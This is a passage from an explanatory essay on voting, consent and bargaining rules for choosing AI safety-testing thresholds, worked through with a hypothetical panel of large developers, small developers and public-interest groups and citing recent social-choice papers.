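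The losers of a draw would press for another. Suppose the panel allows one redraw by majority vote, and each bloc judges a lottery by its expected distance from the result, which is 4.19 for large developers, 3.45 for public-interest groups and 4.51 for small developers. If the first draw produced P, public-interest groups and small developers would outvote large developers by 60 to 40 and force a redraw. If it produced R, large developers and public-interest groups would outvote small developers by 75 to 25. Only Q would stand, because small developers, whose distance from it is 4.47, would narrowly prefer to keep it. Q's overall chance would rise from 50% to 75%, so the panel would no longer be using the probabilities it had agreed on.

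When the options are numbers, the panel could more simply adopt the average of the lottery, 0.3 × (4,8) + 0.5 × (7,6) + 0.2 × (4,4) = (5.5,6.2). Its distances from the three ideals would be 3.94, 3.08 and 4.23, so every bloc would be better off than with the draw. This follows from measuring each bloc's loss by distance, since a point's distance from the average of several others is never more than its average distance from them. A lottery makes more sense when the options can't be averaged, for example when the panel must choose which organisation will run the tests. The next section returns to lotteries, but requires every stakeholder to accept them.

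### Averages and medians in two dimensions

If voters report their ideal points, the panel can calculate a compromise from them without a list of proposals.

The vote-weighted mean of the ideal points is (4.85, 6.5). It minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to those points. Squaring gives extra weight to long distances, so the mean moves towards voters who would otherwise be far from the outcome.

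Feld and Grofman connect the mean to the Borda count, which scores an option by how many others each voter ranks below it. If every combination of two thresholds is an option, these can't be counted because there are infinitely many. Feld and Grofman instead measure the area covered by the options that a voter prefers to the one being scored. Those options fill a circle around the voter's ideal, and the circle's area is proportional to the squared distance between the ideal and the scored option. The mean of the voters' ideals has the smallest total area because it minimizes the sum of these squared distances.

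With one threshold, the circle becomes a line segment twice as long as the distance, and the Borda winner is the median. With three thresholds, it becomes a sphere, and the rule minimises the sum of cubed distances. Distant voters therefore count for more as the number of thresholds grows. These results assume that the options extend far enough in every direction. On scales from 0 to 10, some of the panel's circles extend past the ends of the scales, so the exact Borda winner may differ a little from the mean.

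Even when there is a Condorcet winner, the mean usually differs from it. The mean can also be far from the centre of the yolk, which Feld and Grofman treat as the natural centre of the space. On this panel the mean and the yolk's centre are only about 0.4 steps apart. But adding two voters on opposite sides of the yolk's centre, one near and one far, can pull the mean towards the distant voter while leaving the yolk almost unchanged.

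The geometric median minimises the total unsquared distance to the blocs' preferred points. Weighted by votes, it is at about (4.4, 7.0), compared with (5, 6.27) earlier, when each bloc counted once. On a single scale, it is the ordinary median.

The mean is more sensitive to extreme reports than the geometric median. A bloc with 25 of the 100 votes moves the mean by a quarter of any change in its report, no matter how extreme the report already is. If small developers reported (5,0) instead of (5,2), the mean's coverage would fall from 6.5 to 6, while the geometric median's would stay at about 7.0. Under the geometric median, each bloc pulls the outcome towards its reported point with a strength equal to its votes, whatever the distance, so a change in its report matters only if it changes the direction of the pull.

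Small developers can still gain a little by misreporting. If they claim to want about (6.3, 0), the geometric median moves to about (5, 7.0), which is 0.08 steps closer to their true ideal. Nothing they report could bring the coverage below 6.96 unless other blocs also changed their reports.

The geometric median protects against extreme minorities, but it also selects the preferred position of any bloc with half of the votes, however badly that suits the others. The mean would still be a compromise. The geometric median also depends on how many steps of stringency the panel thinks one step of coverage is worth, which the mean does not.

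Unlike taking a separate median for each threshold, each rule gives the same result whether the panel votes on stringency and coverage or on burden and balance. Neither result is stable, however, because no combination of thresholds is.

### What strategic voting makes impossible

Many of these rules reward voters for misreporting their rankings. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a general result that explains why. If a rule always picks exactly one winner, doesn't use chance, and has at least three possible outcomes, then either one voter is a dictator or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting. Like Arrow's theorem, this result assumes that voters may have any rankings.

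On the panel, small developers can easily gain by misreporting their ranking. The Borda count, minimax, ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule all choose P, which small developers like least. If small developers claim to rank Q first and R second, Q gets 60 first-choice votes and all four rules switch to Q, which small developers prefer to P. Large developers can't reverse this by changing their own ranking. Under the Borda count, for example, Q would have 120 points, and large developers could raise P to at most 115 and R to at most 105.

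Q already wins under instant runoff, so small developers would gain nothing there. Large developers could gain by casting eight of their 40 votes with R first. P would then have 32 first choices, R 33 and Q 35. The panel would eliminate P, and R would beat Q by 65 to 35.

The theorem has several exceptions. A choice between only two options is safe from misreporting, and so is the median on a single scale if preferences are single-peaked. With two thresholds, taking the median of each separately protects against misreporting by a single bloc, but this protection is fragile. Kim Border and James Jordan showed that once the rule must allow for preferences on one issue that depend even slightly on the other, only dictatorship is both strategy-proof and certain to respect a unanimous choice. Small developers who want lighter tests as coverage rises have such preferences.

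A panel could also use chance to choose a winner. Under a rule called random dictatorship, it would draw one of its 100 votes at random and adopt that voter's favourite. P would have a 40% chance of winning, Q 35% and R 25%. Nobody could gain by lying, since a ballot matters only if it is drawn. But the rule would never choose (5,6), because it is nobody's favourite. Maximal lotteries can choose such compromises, but voters can gain by lying. If small developers submitted the same false ranking as before, Q would be certain to win, which they would narrowly prefer to the lottery produced by their honest ranking.

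The theorem implies only that manipulation is sometimes possible. To manipulate the result, voters need to know roughly how others will vote. Voters in a large consultation with secret ballots may not know this, but three blocs that have negotiated for months probably do.

### How much a ranking leaves out

A ranking doesn't show how strongly a voter prefers one option to another. Large developers rank P above R, and would do so whether R was slightly worse for them or intolerable. Metric distortion measures how much worse than the best option a rule's choice can be when the rule uses only rankings.

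The framework places voters and options in a space, as in the spatial model, and measures how poorly an option suits a voter by the distance between them. A rule uses only the rankings, not the distances. Its distortion is the average distance from voters to the option it chooses, divided by the average distance to the best option, in the worst case over all positions that fit the rankings.

*Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) explains the basic limit of rules that use only rankings with an example of two voters who disagree about options a and b, which are 4 steps apart. If the voter who prefers a is at a, and the other is halfway between the options and only just prefers b, then a's total distance from the voters is 0 + 2 = 2 and b's is 4 + 2 = 6. But b's supporter could instead be at b, with a's supporter in the middle. The rankings are the same either way,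 so whichever option a deterministic rule picks may be three times as bad as the other. Tossing a coin gives an expected total of 4, which is only twice the best.

No deterministic rule can therefore guarantee a distortion below 3. In 2020, Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved that a rule can achieve 3 with any number of voters and options. Many familiar rules do worse, such as ranked pairs, whose distortion can reach at least 5. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a Condorcet winner can be three times as far from voters on average as the best option.

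Plurality Veto, which Kizilkaya and Kempe introduced in 2022, achieves the bound of 3 with a simple procedure. Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing one point from the option they like least that still has points, and the last option with points left wins. On the safety panel, P wins whichever order the three blocs vote in. Taking turns is slow with many voters, and *Tree Plurality Veto* (2026) looks for versions that need only a few rounds. Like random dictatorship, Plurality Veto can only pick an option that at least one voter ranks first.

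Lotteries can guarantee a distortion below 3, and the best possible guarantee is now nearly known. A lower bound from 2022 shows that no lottery can guarantee a distortion below about 2.1126. In 2024 the best known guarantee was 2.753. Two independent papers in 2026 reduced it to 2.5, Shah reduced it further to 2.1441, and Cai and colleagues reduced it to 2.1248. Shah obtained the proofs with GPT-5.6 Sol and verified them, and Cai and colleagues credit the same model and GPT-6 Astra with the main ideas in their analysis.

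Newer rules generalise maximal lotteries, which guarantee only a distortion of 3. In the simplest version, one player draws two options from the lottery and an opponent names a third. A randomly chosen voter then picks a favourite from the three. The lottery's probabilities ensure that the voter picks the opponent's option at most a third of the time. Drawing the final winner once from this lottery guarantees a distortion of 7/3, or about 2.33. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) shows that a rule can keep distortion below 3 even when it draws from only a fixed number of options, however long the list.

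These guarantees assume that costs are distances. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) explains that without this assumption, the worst case for deterministic rules grows with the square of the number of options.

The worst case is also a poor guide to a typical one. Weighted by votes, the panel's average distance is 3.72 to P, 4.05 to Q and 4.33 to R, so the worst of the three is only 16% farther away on average than the best. The geometric median has the smallest average distance of all combinations, at 3.61. If the panel can get honest reports of ideal points, it can avoid the distortion that comes from rankings.

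A low total distance may still be the wrong goal for a safety rule. It gives equal weight to steps towards tests that are too strict and tests that are too lax, and to one bloc's inconvenience and another's danger. A panel that thinks accidents are worse than delays would have to build that judgement into the distances or the votes.

The table sets out what each rule produces for the three blocs.

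| Rule | Result in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | P | Adding one losing proposal can change the winner |
| Minimax | P | Several versions of one proposal can cause it to lose |
| Ranked pairs | P | With four or more proposals, voters can gain by staying away |
| Kemeny | P | Copies of a losing proposal can change the winner |
| Instant runoff | Q | It can eliminate a compromise that beats every rival, and voters can gain by staying away |
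| Plurality Veto | P | It can't choose a compromise that is nobody's first choice |
| Maximal lottery | P 30%, Q 50%, R 20% | The result is unpredictable, and losers will want another draw |
| Random dictatorship | P 40%, Q 35%, R 25% | The result is unpredictable and never a compromise that is nobody's first choice |
| Weighted mean | (4.85,6.5) | Exaggerated reports move the result |
| Geometric median | About (4.4,7.0) | A bloc with half of the votes gets its ideal point |

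## Consent, vetoes and bargaining

A ranking also doesn't show which proposals a voter would refuse. A panel that decides by consent asks each stakeholder which proposals they could accept, then looks for thresholds acceptable to everyone or nearly everyone.

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has funded Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems, a project led by the computer scientist Markus Brill. It was part of a programme to build what ARIA called "gatekeepers", AI systems meant to understand and reduce the safety risks of other AI systems. Someone has to decide how much risk a gatekeeper should allow. In *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asked for voting mechanisms or "quantitative bargaining solutions" for cases where stakeholders' goals and risk tolerances can't be reconciled. ARIA (2024) offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months of work on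 this and related social questions. ARIA has since turned the programme towards mathematical assurance tools and cybersecurity, but two 2026 papers it funded deal directly with consent.

### Three grounds for refusing consent

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask voters to rank the options and say which ones they find acceptable. Their rules then produce a list of the options that have the group's consent. The list can contain any number of options, including all or none, and a later decision picks from it. The paper gives three reasons to leave an option off: too few people accept it, it disproportionately disadvantages a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

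An approval threshold deals with the first reason. An option passes if at least a fixed share of voters, such as half, accept it. Dong and colleagues prove that approval thresholds are the only rules that assess each option independently of the others, treat all voters alike, treat two options alike if every voter values them equally, and never cause an option that would pass to fail because one more voter accepts it. But a threshold of one half lets 51% of voters adopt the option that the other 49% like least.

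To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues adapt an idea that Hervé Moulin published in 1981. A group should be able to rule out a share of the options equal to its share of the votes, whatever everybody else does. Under their Disapproval Veto Core (DVC), a group of s voters out of n can block an option if none of them accepts it and

share of all options that every member prefers to it > 1 − s/n

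To block an option, a group with 25 of the panel's 100 votes must prefer more than 75% of the options to it. If its members agree on their ranking, they can block roughly the worst quarter of the list. In effect, each voter has an equal share of veto power, and all the shares together are just too small to exclude every option. Some option therefore always survives, though it may be one that nobody accepts.

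Doubling the budgets would solve that problem, because any group with more than half of the votes could then block whatever it rejects. But a quarter of the voters could also block half of the options. An option could also regain consent when more opponents joined the vote, because each newcomer reduces the existing opponents' share of the votes. Dong and colleagues found examples of this in 56 of 60 cases about allocating kidneys.

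Their Approval-Weighted Veto Core (AWVC) instead gives opponents more power when an option has fewer supporters. It replaces n, the number of voters, with a, the number who accept the option:

share of all options that every member prefers to it > 1 − s/a

If more than half of the voters reject an option, they can always block it, because s (the votes against) is larger than a (the votes for) and the right-hand side is negative. If 25 votes reject an option and 75 accept it, s/a is one third, and the 25 can block about a third of the options. In general, s voters out of n can always block a share s/(n − s) of the options.

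| Group's share of the votes | Share it can block under the DVC | Under the AWVC | Under the DVC with doubled budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 35% | 35% | 54% | 70% |
| 40% | 40% | 67% | 80% |

If each bloc accepts whatever it prefers to having no tests, (0,0), large developers and public-interest groups accept P, Q and R. Small developers accept Q and R but reject P, which is 6.08 steps from their ideal, compared with 5.39 for no tests. With 75 votes of acceptance, P easily passes a threshold of one half. Small developers can block P under the AWVC but not under the DVC. They prefer about 73% of all combinations of stringency and coverage to P, which is more than the 66.7% they need under the AWVC but just short of the 75% they need under the DVC.

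The result also depends on which other proposals are on the list. If the panel considers only P, Q and R, small developers prefer exactly two-thirds of the options to P, which isn't enough to block it under either rule. If somebody adds the compromise (5,6), small developers prefer three-quarters of the options to P and can block it under the AWVC. Someone who wants to remove a proposal could therefore add others that its opponents like better.

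Dong and colleagues adapt the Smith set to handle the third reason, a clearly better option. The Smith set contains every option that can reach each of the others through a chain of majority wins or ties. In their version, a voter counts in favour of x over y if they accept x but not y, or if they reject both and prefer x. A voter who accepts both counts for neither. If everyone accepts some of the options, only those survive. In the example, Q and R would survive and P would not. Applying this test to the options left by the AWVC respects all three reasons.

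### How the rules did on five datasets

Dong and colleagues compared the rules on 1,048 cases. In the CoVal dataset, people ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. Nine cases came from surveys at real elections, and 600 used simulated voters. The other two datasets combined real moral judgements with invented options. One applied 301 people's priorities to imaginary kidney patients, and the other applied 137 countries' preferences, estimated from the Moral Machine experiment, to policies for self-driving cars.

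| Dataset | Cases | Cases where a majority threshold admits an option that a minority could block under the DVC | Cases where the DVC admits an option that most voters reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Simulated voters | 600 | 115 | 347 |
| Elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney patients | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Self-driving cars | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The AWVC avoided both errors in every case. Its definition guarantees this, so the experiments add no evidence for it, but they do show that the errors are common. The simulations most like choosing a single threshold placed voters and options on a line, with each voter accepting every option within a fixed distance. In 68 of 100 such cases, a majority threshold admitted an option that a minority could block. When voters and options were spread over two dimensions, this happened in only two of 100.

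In 175 of the CoVal cases, everyone accepted at least one answer. The AWVC still admitted other answers in 132 of these cases, and adding the Smith-set test removed them all.

None of the datasets concerns safety thresholds. In the kidney patient and self-driving car datasets, the researchers also had to infer what each voter would accept, so those results depend partly on the cutoff they chose.

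### Too many options, or none

On the safety panel, a consent rule may leave the blocs far from a decision. If each bloc accepts whatever it likes better than no tests, all three accept about 54% of all combinations of stringency and coverage, and even the AWVC with the Smith-set test keeps all of these on the list. But if each bloc accepts only combinations less than three steps from its ideal, no two blocs accept the same combination, so none has majority support and the AWVC produces an empty list.

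Dong and colleagues don't regard a long list or an empty one as a failure, since they want only to exclude options that nobody could defend to the people affected. A panel that must adopt one threshold needs another rule to choose from a long list. If the list is empty, the panel needs new proposals or members willing to accept more options.

The Smith-set test doesn't always shorten the list. On the kidney data, it left about one patient in 100, even though no patient was accepted by everyone. But if no bloc on the safety panel accepted anything, the test would be the same as ordinary majority voting. Nearly all combinations would then lie in one cycle, as expected from McKelvey's 1979 theorem, so the test would exclude almost nothing. It would even keep (0,0), though every bloc prefers (5,6).

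Dong and colleagues also assume that voters answer honestly, but a voter loses nothing by rejecting an option and may help to block it. Small developers accept Q but prefer R. Under the AWVC, they could block Q by claiming to reject it and to prefer more than two-thirds of all combinations to it. Since they can also block P, only R would remain of the three proposals.

Some rules for combining what people accept on a single scale do resist misreporting. In *The Limits of Tolerance*, Alan Miller (2026; not the Nicholas Miller who wrote on the spatial model) considers people who each state a range of acceptable values. An endpoint rule sets a collective range that runs from, say, the 50th lowest of the lower ends to the 50th highest of the upper ends. Nobody can gain by misreporting, provided that people like a collective range less as its ends move away from those of their own range.

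Suppose large developers accept a stringency of 0 to 4, small developers 3 to 7 and public-interest groups 6 to 10. This endpoint rule gives a range of 3 to 7. If the panel voted on each value separately, majorities would accept 3 to 4 and 6 to 7 but reject everything in between, including 5, the median ideal. The endpoint rule closes this gap, so it also permits a stringency of 5, which holders of 75 votes consider unacceptable.

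### Mixtures that everyone accepts

In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) require every stakeholder's acceptance but let the developer mix options. For example, the developer could send 90% of requests to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a more robust one. Each stakeholder scores every option from 0 to 1 and accepts a mixture if its average score, weighted by each option's share, reaches their minimum.

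| Stakeholder | Score for option 1 | Score for option 2 | Score for option 3 | Minimum | Score for the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single option is acceptable to everyone, because stakeholder 2 rejects option 1, stakeholder 3 rejects option 2, and stakeholder 1 rejects option 3. But all three accept a mixture of 25% option 1, 60% option 2 and 15% option 3. For stakeholder 1, the mixture scores 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.64, above the minimum of 0.6.

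A developer wouldn't normally know these scores, so Choo and colleagues show how to find such a mixture from yes-or-no answers. Asked about each option alone, stakeholder 2 accepts only option 2. The developer can then offer mixtures of options 1 and 2, halving the range of possible turning points each time, and find that stakeholder 2 accepts once option 2's share reaches 62.5%. For mixtures of options 2 and 3, the turning point is 40%. If all possible mixtures are drawn as a triangle with a pure option at each corner, a straight line through these two points separates the mixtures stakeholder 2 accepts from those they reject.

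The developer often doesn't need to learn everyone's line. It can propose a mixture and ask each stakeholder whether they accept it. When someone refuses, the developer learns that person's line and proposes a new mixture that satisfies all the lines it knows. The process ends with either a mixture that everyone accepts or a proof that none exists. If none exists, there is always a group of stakeholders, no larger than the number of options, whose lines no mixture can satisfy together. Identifying this group tells the developer whose requirements it would have to meet in some new way.

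The number of questions needed to learn one stakeholder's line grows in proportion to the number of options. Making the answers ten times as precise adds only a few questions per option. In the worst case, the total number of questions grows with the square of the number of stakeholders, because the developer may have to check each new mixture with nearly everyone. A randomised version needs fewer questions on average when there are many stakeholders and few options, and it learns the lines of only a small fraction of the stakeholders. Under any method, the number of questions grows at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders.

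If no mixture satisfies everyone, the developer might want to satisfy as many stakeholders as possible. Choo and colleagues show that this problem is NP-hard even when the developer knows everyone's scores, so probably no method solves every large case quickly. They assume that each stakeholder answers consistently, and they do not consider strategic answers.

### Catastrophic risk on average

Judging a mixture by its average makes sense for frequent, minor harms. If a model gives a useless answer to one request in 50 and users can tolerate one in 100, sending half the requests to a model that never does this brings the rate down to what they can tolerate. The average is misleading for catastrophic misuse, where a single success may be enough. Suppose a developer sends a random 10% of requests to a model that would help someone build a weapon, and the rest to one that would refuse. A user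 who asks 50 times has a 99.5% chance of reaching the dangerous model at least once.

The developer could instead draw lots once and release a single model. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the other has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. A draw with a 9% chance of selecting the dangerous model meets the limit on average, and before the draw that average correctly describes the danger. But if the draw selects the dangerous model, people face ten times the risk they agreed to and have good reason to withdraw their consent.

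Established safety rules also use averages, but more narrowly. Aviation rules limit the average rate of catastrophic failures per flight-hour, and each aircraft design has to meet that limit, so a manufacturer can't offset a dangerous design with a very safe one.

In Choo and colleagues' framework, a stakeholder can set a red line by scoring a forbidden option 0 and every other option 1, with a minimum acceptable score of 1. The stakeholder will then reject any mixture that includes the forbidden option, but can no longer use the scores to express preferences among the remaining options.

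### Nash bargaining

Choo and colleagues note that people often judge whether a proposal is acceptable by comparing it with what would otherwise happen. Bargaining theorists also use this comparison to choose among proposals that everyone accepts. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed measuring each party's gain over the default and choosing the agreement with the largest product of gains.

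He proved that, for two parties, this is the only solution that meets four conditions. First, no other agreement would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Second, parties in identical positions gain equally. Third, the units in which each party measures its gains don't affect the outcome. Fourth, removing an agreement that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome. The proof assumes that the parties can also agree on lotteries between agreements. The solution extends to larger groups in which everyone has to agree.

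Suppose the safety panel's default is no tests, (0,0), and its three blocs have equal weight. Suppose also that a bloc's gain from a proposal is how much closer the proposal is than the default to the bloc's ideal point.

| Proposal | Large developers' gain | Public-interest groups' gain | Small developers' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (4,8) | 6.25 | 7.31 | −0.70 | Not acceptable to all |
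| Q (7,6) | 2.86 | 9.08 | 0.91 | 24 |
| R (4,4) | 3.77 | 5.66 | 3.15 | 67 |
| (5,6) | 4.64 | 7.71 | 1.39 | 50 |

P leaves small developers worse off than having no tests, so they would refuse it. R has the largest product of gains because its gains are the most even. Although (5,6) gets 75 of the 100 votes against R, its product is smaller because small developers gain less than half as much from it as from R. Of all possible combinations, (4.6,4.4) has the largest product, at about 71.

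Each of the panel's three original proposals wins under some default.

| Default | Product for P | Product for Q | Product for R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests, (0,0) | Small developers refuse | 24 | 67 | R |
| The strictest tests for every model, (10,10) | Public-interest groups refuse | 8 | Public-interest groups refuse | Q |
| Very light tests for every model, (1,10) | 2 | Large developers refuse | Large developers refuse | P |

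With (10,10) as the default, the best possible combination is about (7.25,7.6), which is much stricter and broader than (4.6,4.4). The blocs have the same ideals in both cases, and only the outcome if they fail to agree is different.

Even with an agreed default, the panel has to decide how good that default is for each bloc. Stringency is irrelevant when coverage is 0, so small developers might treat having no tests as (5,0). The default would then be closer to their ideal than R is, and they would refuse all three proposals.

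A bloc can also gain by exaggerating how much it likes the default. Public-interest groups prefer Q to R, so they might claim that tests as light as those in R would give false assurance and be worse than none. If the other blocs believed them, Q would be the only proposal left that all three accept. The bluff is hard to detect because the argument could be sincere.

### Paying for agreement

Compensation can make an unacceptable proposal acceptable. Small developers lose 0.70 steps under P compared with no tests, while the other two blocs gain a combined 13.56. Large developers could pay for some of the small developers' tests. Alternatively, the panel could set up a shared testing facility or give small developers more time to comply.

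If a step were worth the same amount of money to everyone, the blocs could choose the proposal with the largest total gain and divide that gain through payments. The totals are 12.86 steps for P, 12.85 for Q and 12.58 for R, so the blocs would choose P by a small margin. Nash's solution would then give each bloc a third of the total, or 4.29 steps. To reach that split, large developers would pay the equivalent of 1.96 steps and public-interest groups 3.03, and small developers would receive 4.99.

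With payments, the default would no longer affect the choice of threshold. If the default were (10,10), the blocs would still choose P, but public-interest groups would receive 3.98 instead of paying 3.03. This is an example of the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that if people can bargain freely and without cost, legal rights determine who pays but not what they agree to do.

Real stakeholders are unlikely to meet those conditions. Public-interest groups usually have much less money than developers, so they may be unable to pay for protection that matters greatly to the people they represent. Those people may also object to paying someone not to expose them to danger. Money can't fully compensate for deaths. A bloc that expects to be paid for its losses also has reason to overstate them.

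Under majority rule, payments would also let two blocs make the third bear the costs. A veto prevents this because every bloc can insist on doing at least as well as under the default. But a veto also lets the last bloc to agree demand most of the gain. If each of the 100 votes belonged to a separate member with a veto, any one of them could do the same.

### Who benefits from a veto

A stakeholder who likes the default gains the most from a veto. If the current policy is (2,8), large developers can use their veto to keep it, and the other blocs cannot use theirs to change it. Large developers could also keep it under a supermajority requirement, but that rule protects only groups with enough votes to block a change, while a veto lets even the smallest group block one.

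Bargaining also favours the groups that dislike the default least, though less obviously. With no tests as the default, the combination with the largest product of gains is 2.4 steps from small developers' ideal, 4.5 from large developers' and 4.9 from public-interest groups'. Dislike of the default increases in the same order. Public-interest groups get the least favourable terms because they have the most to lose if talks fail.

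Whether this is unfair depends on what the default represents. Someone who thinks companies should be free to release a product until others show that it is dangerous will see no tests as the natural default, while someone who thinks nobody may expose others to serious risk without their consent will start from no release. Both can appeal to consent, either that of the companies a rule would restrict or that of the people a model might harm. Giving everyone a veto doesn't settle this disagreement, because it protects whichever default the panel has already chosen.

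Dong and colleagues' proportional vetoes don't favour the default in this way if it is listed as one of the options. Public-interest groups prefer every other combination to (0,0), so their 35 votes could block it under either the DVC or the AWVC. The law would still need to specify what applies if no option has consent.

A panel could instead choose a default that puts pressure on the groups most able to delay. If developers couldn't release a new model until everyone agreed on a threshold, they would have a strong reason to reach agreement. But their opponents, including any who simply want to stop the release, could then gain by delaying. Like a supermajority requirement, a veto could apply in one direction only. People exposed to the risk could then veto lighter tests, but nobody could veto stricter ones, even if the costs of those tests far exceeded any benefit.
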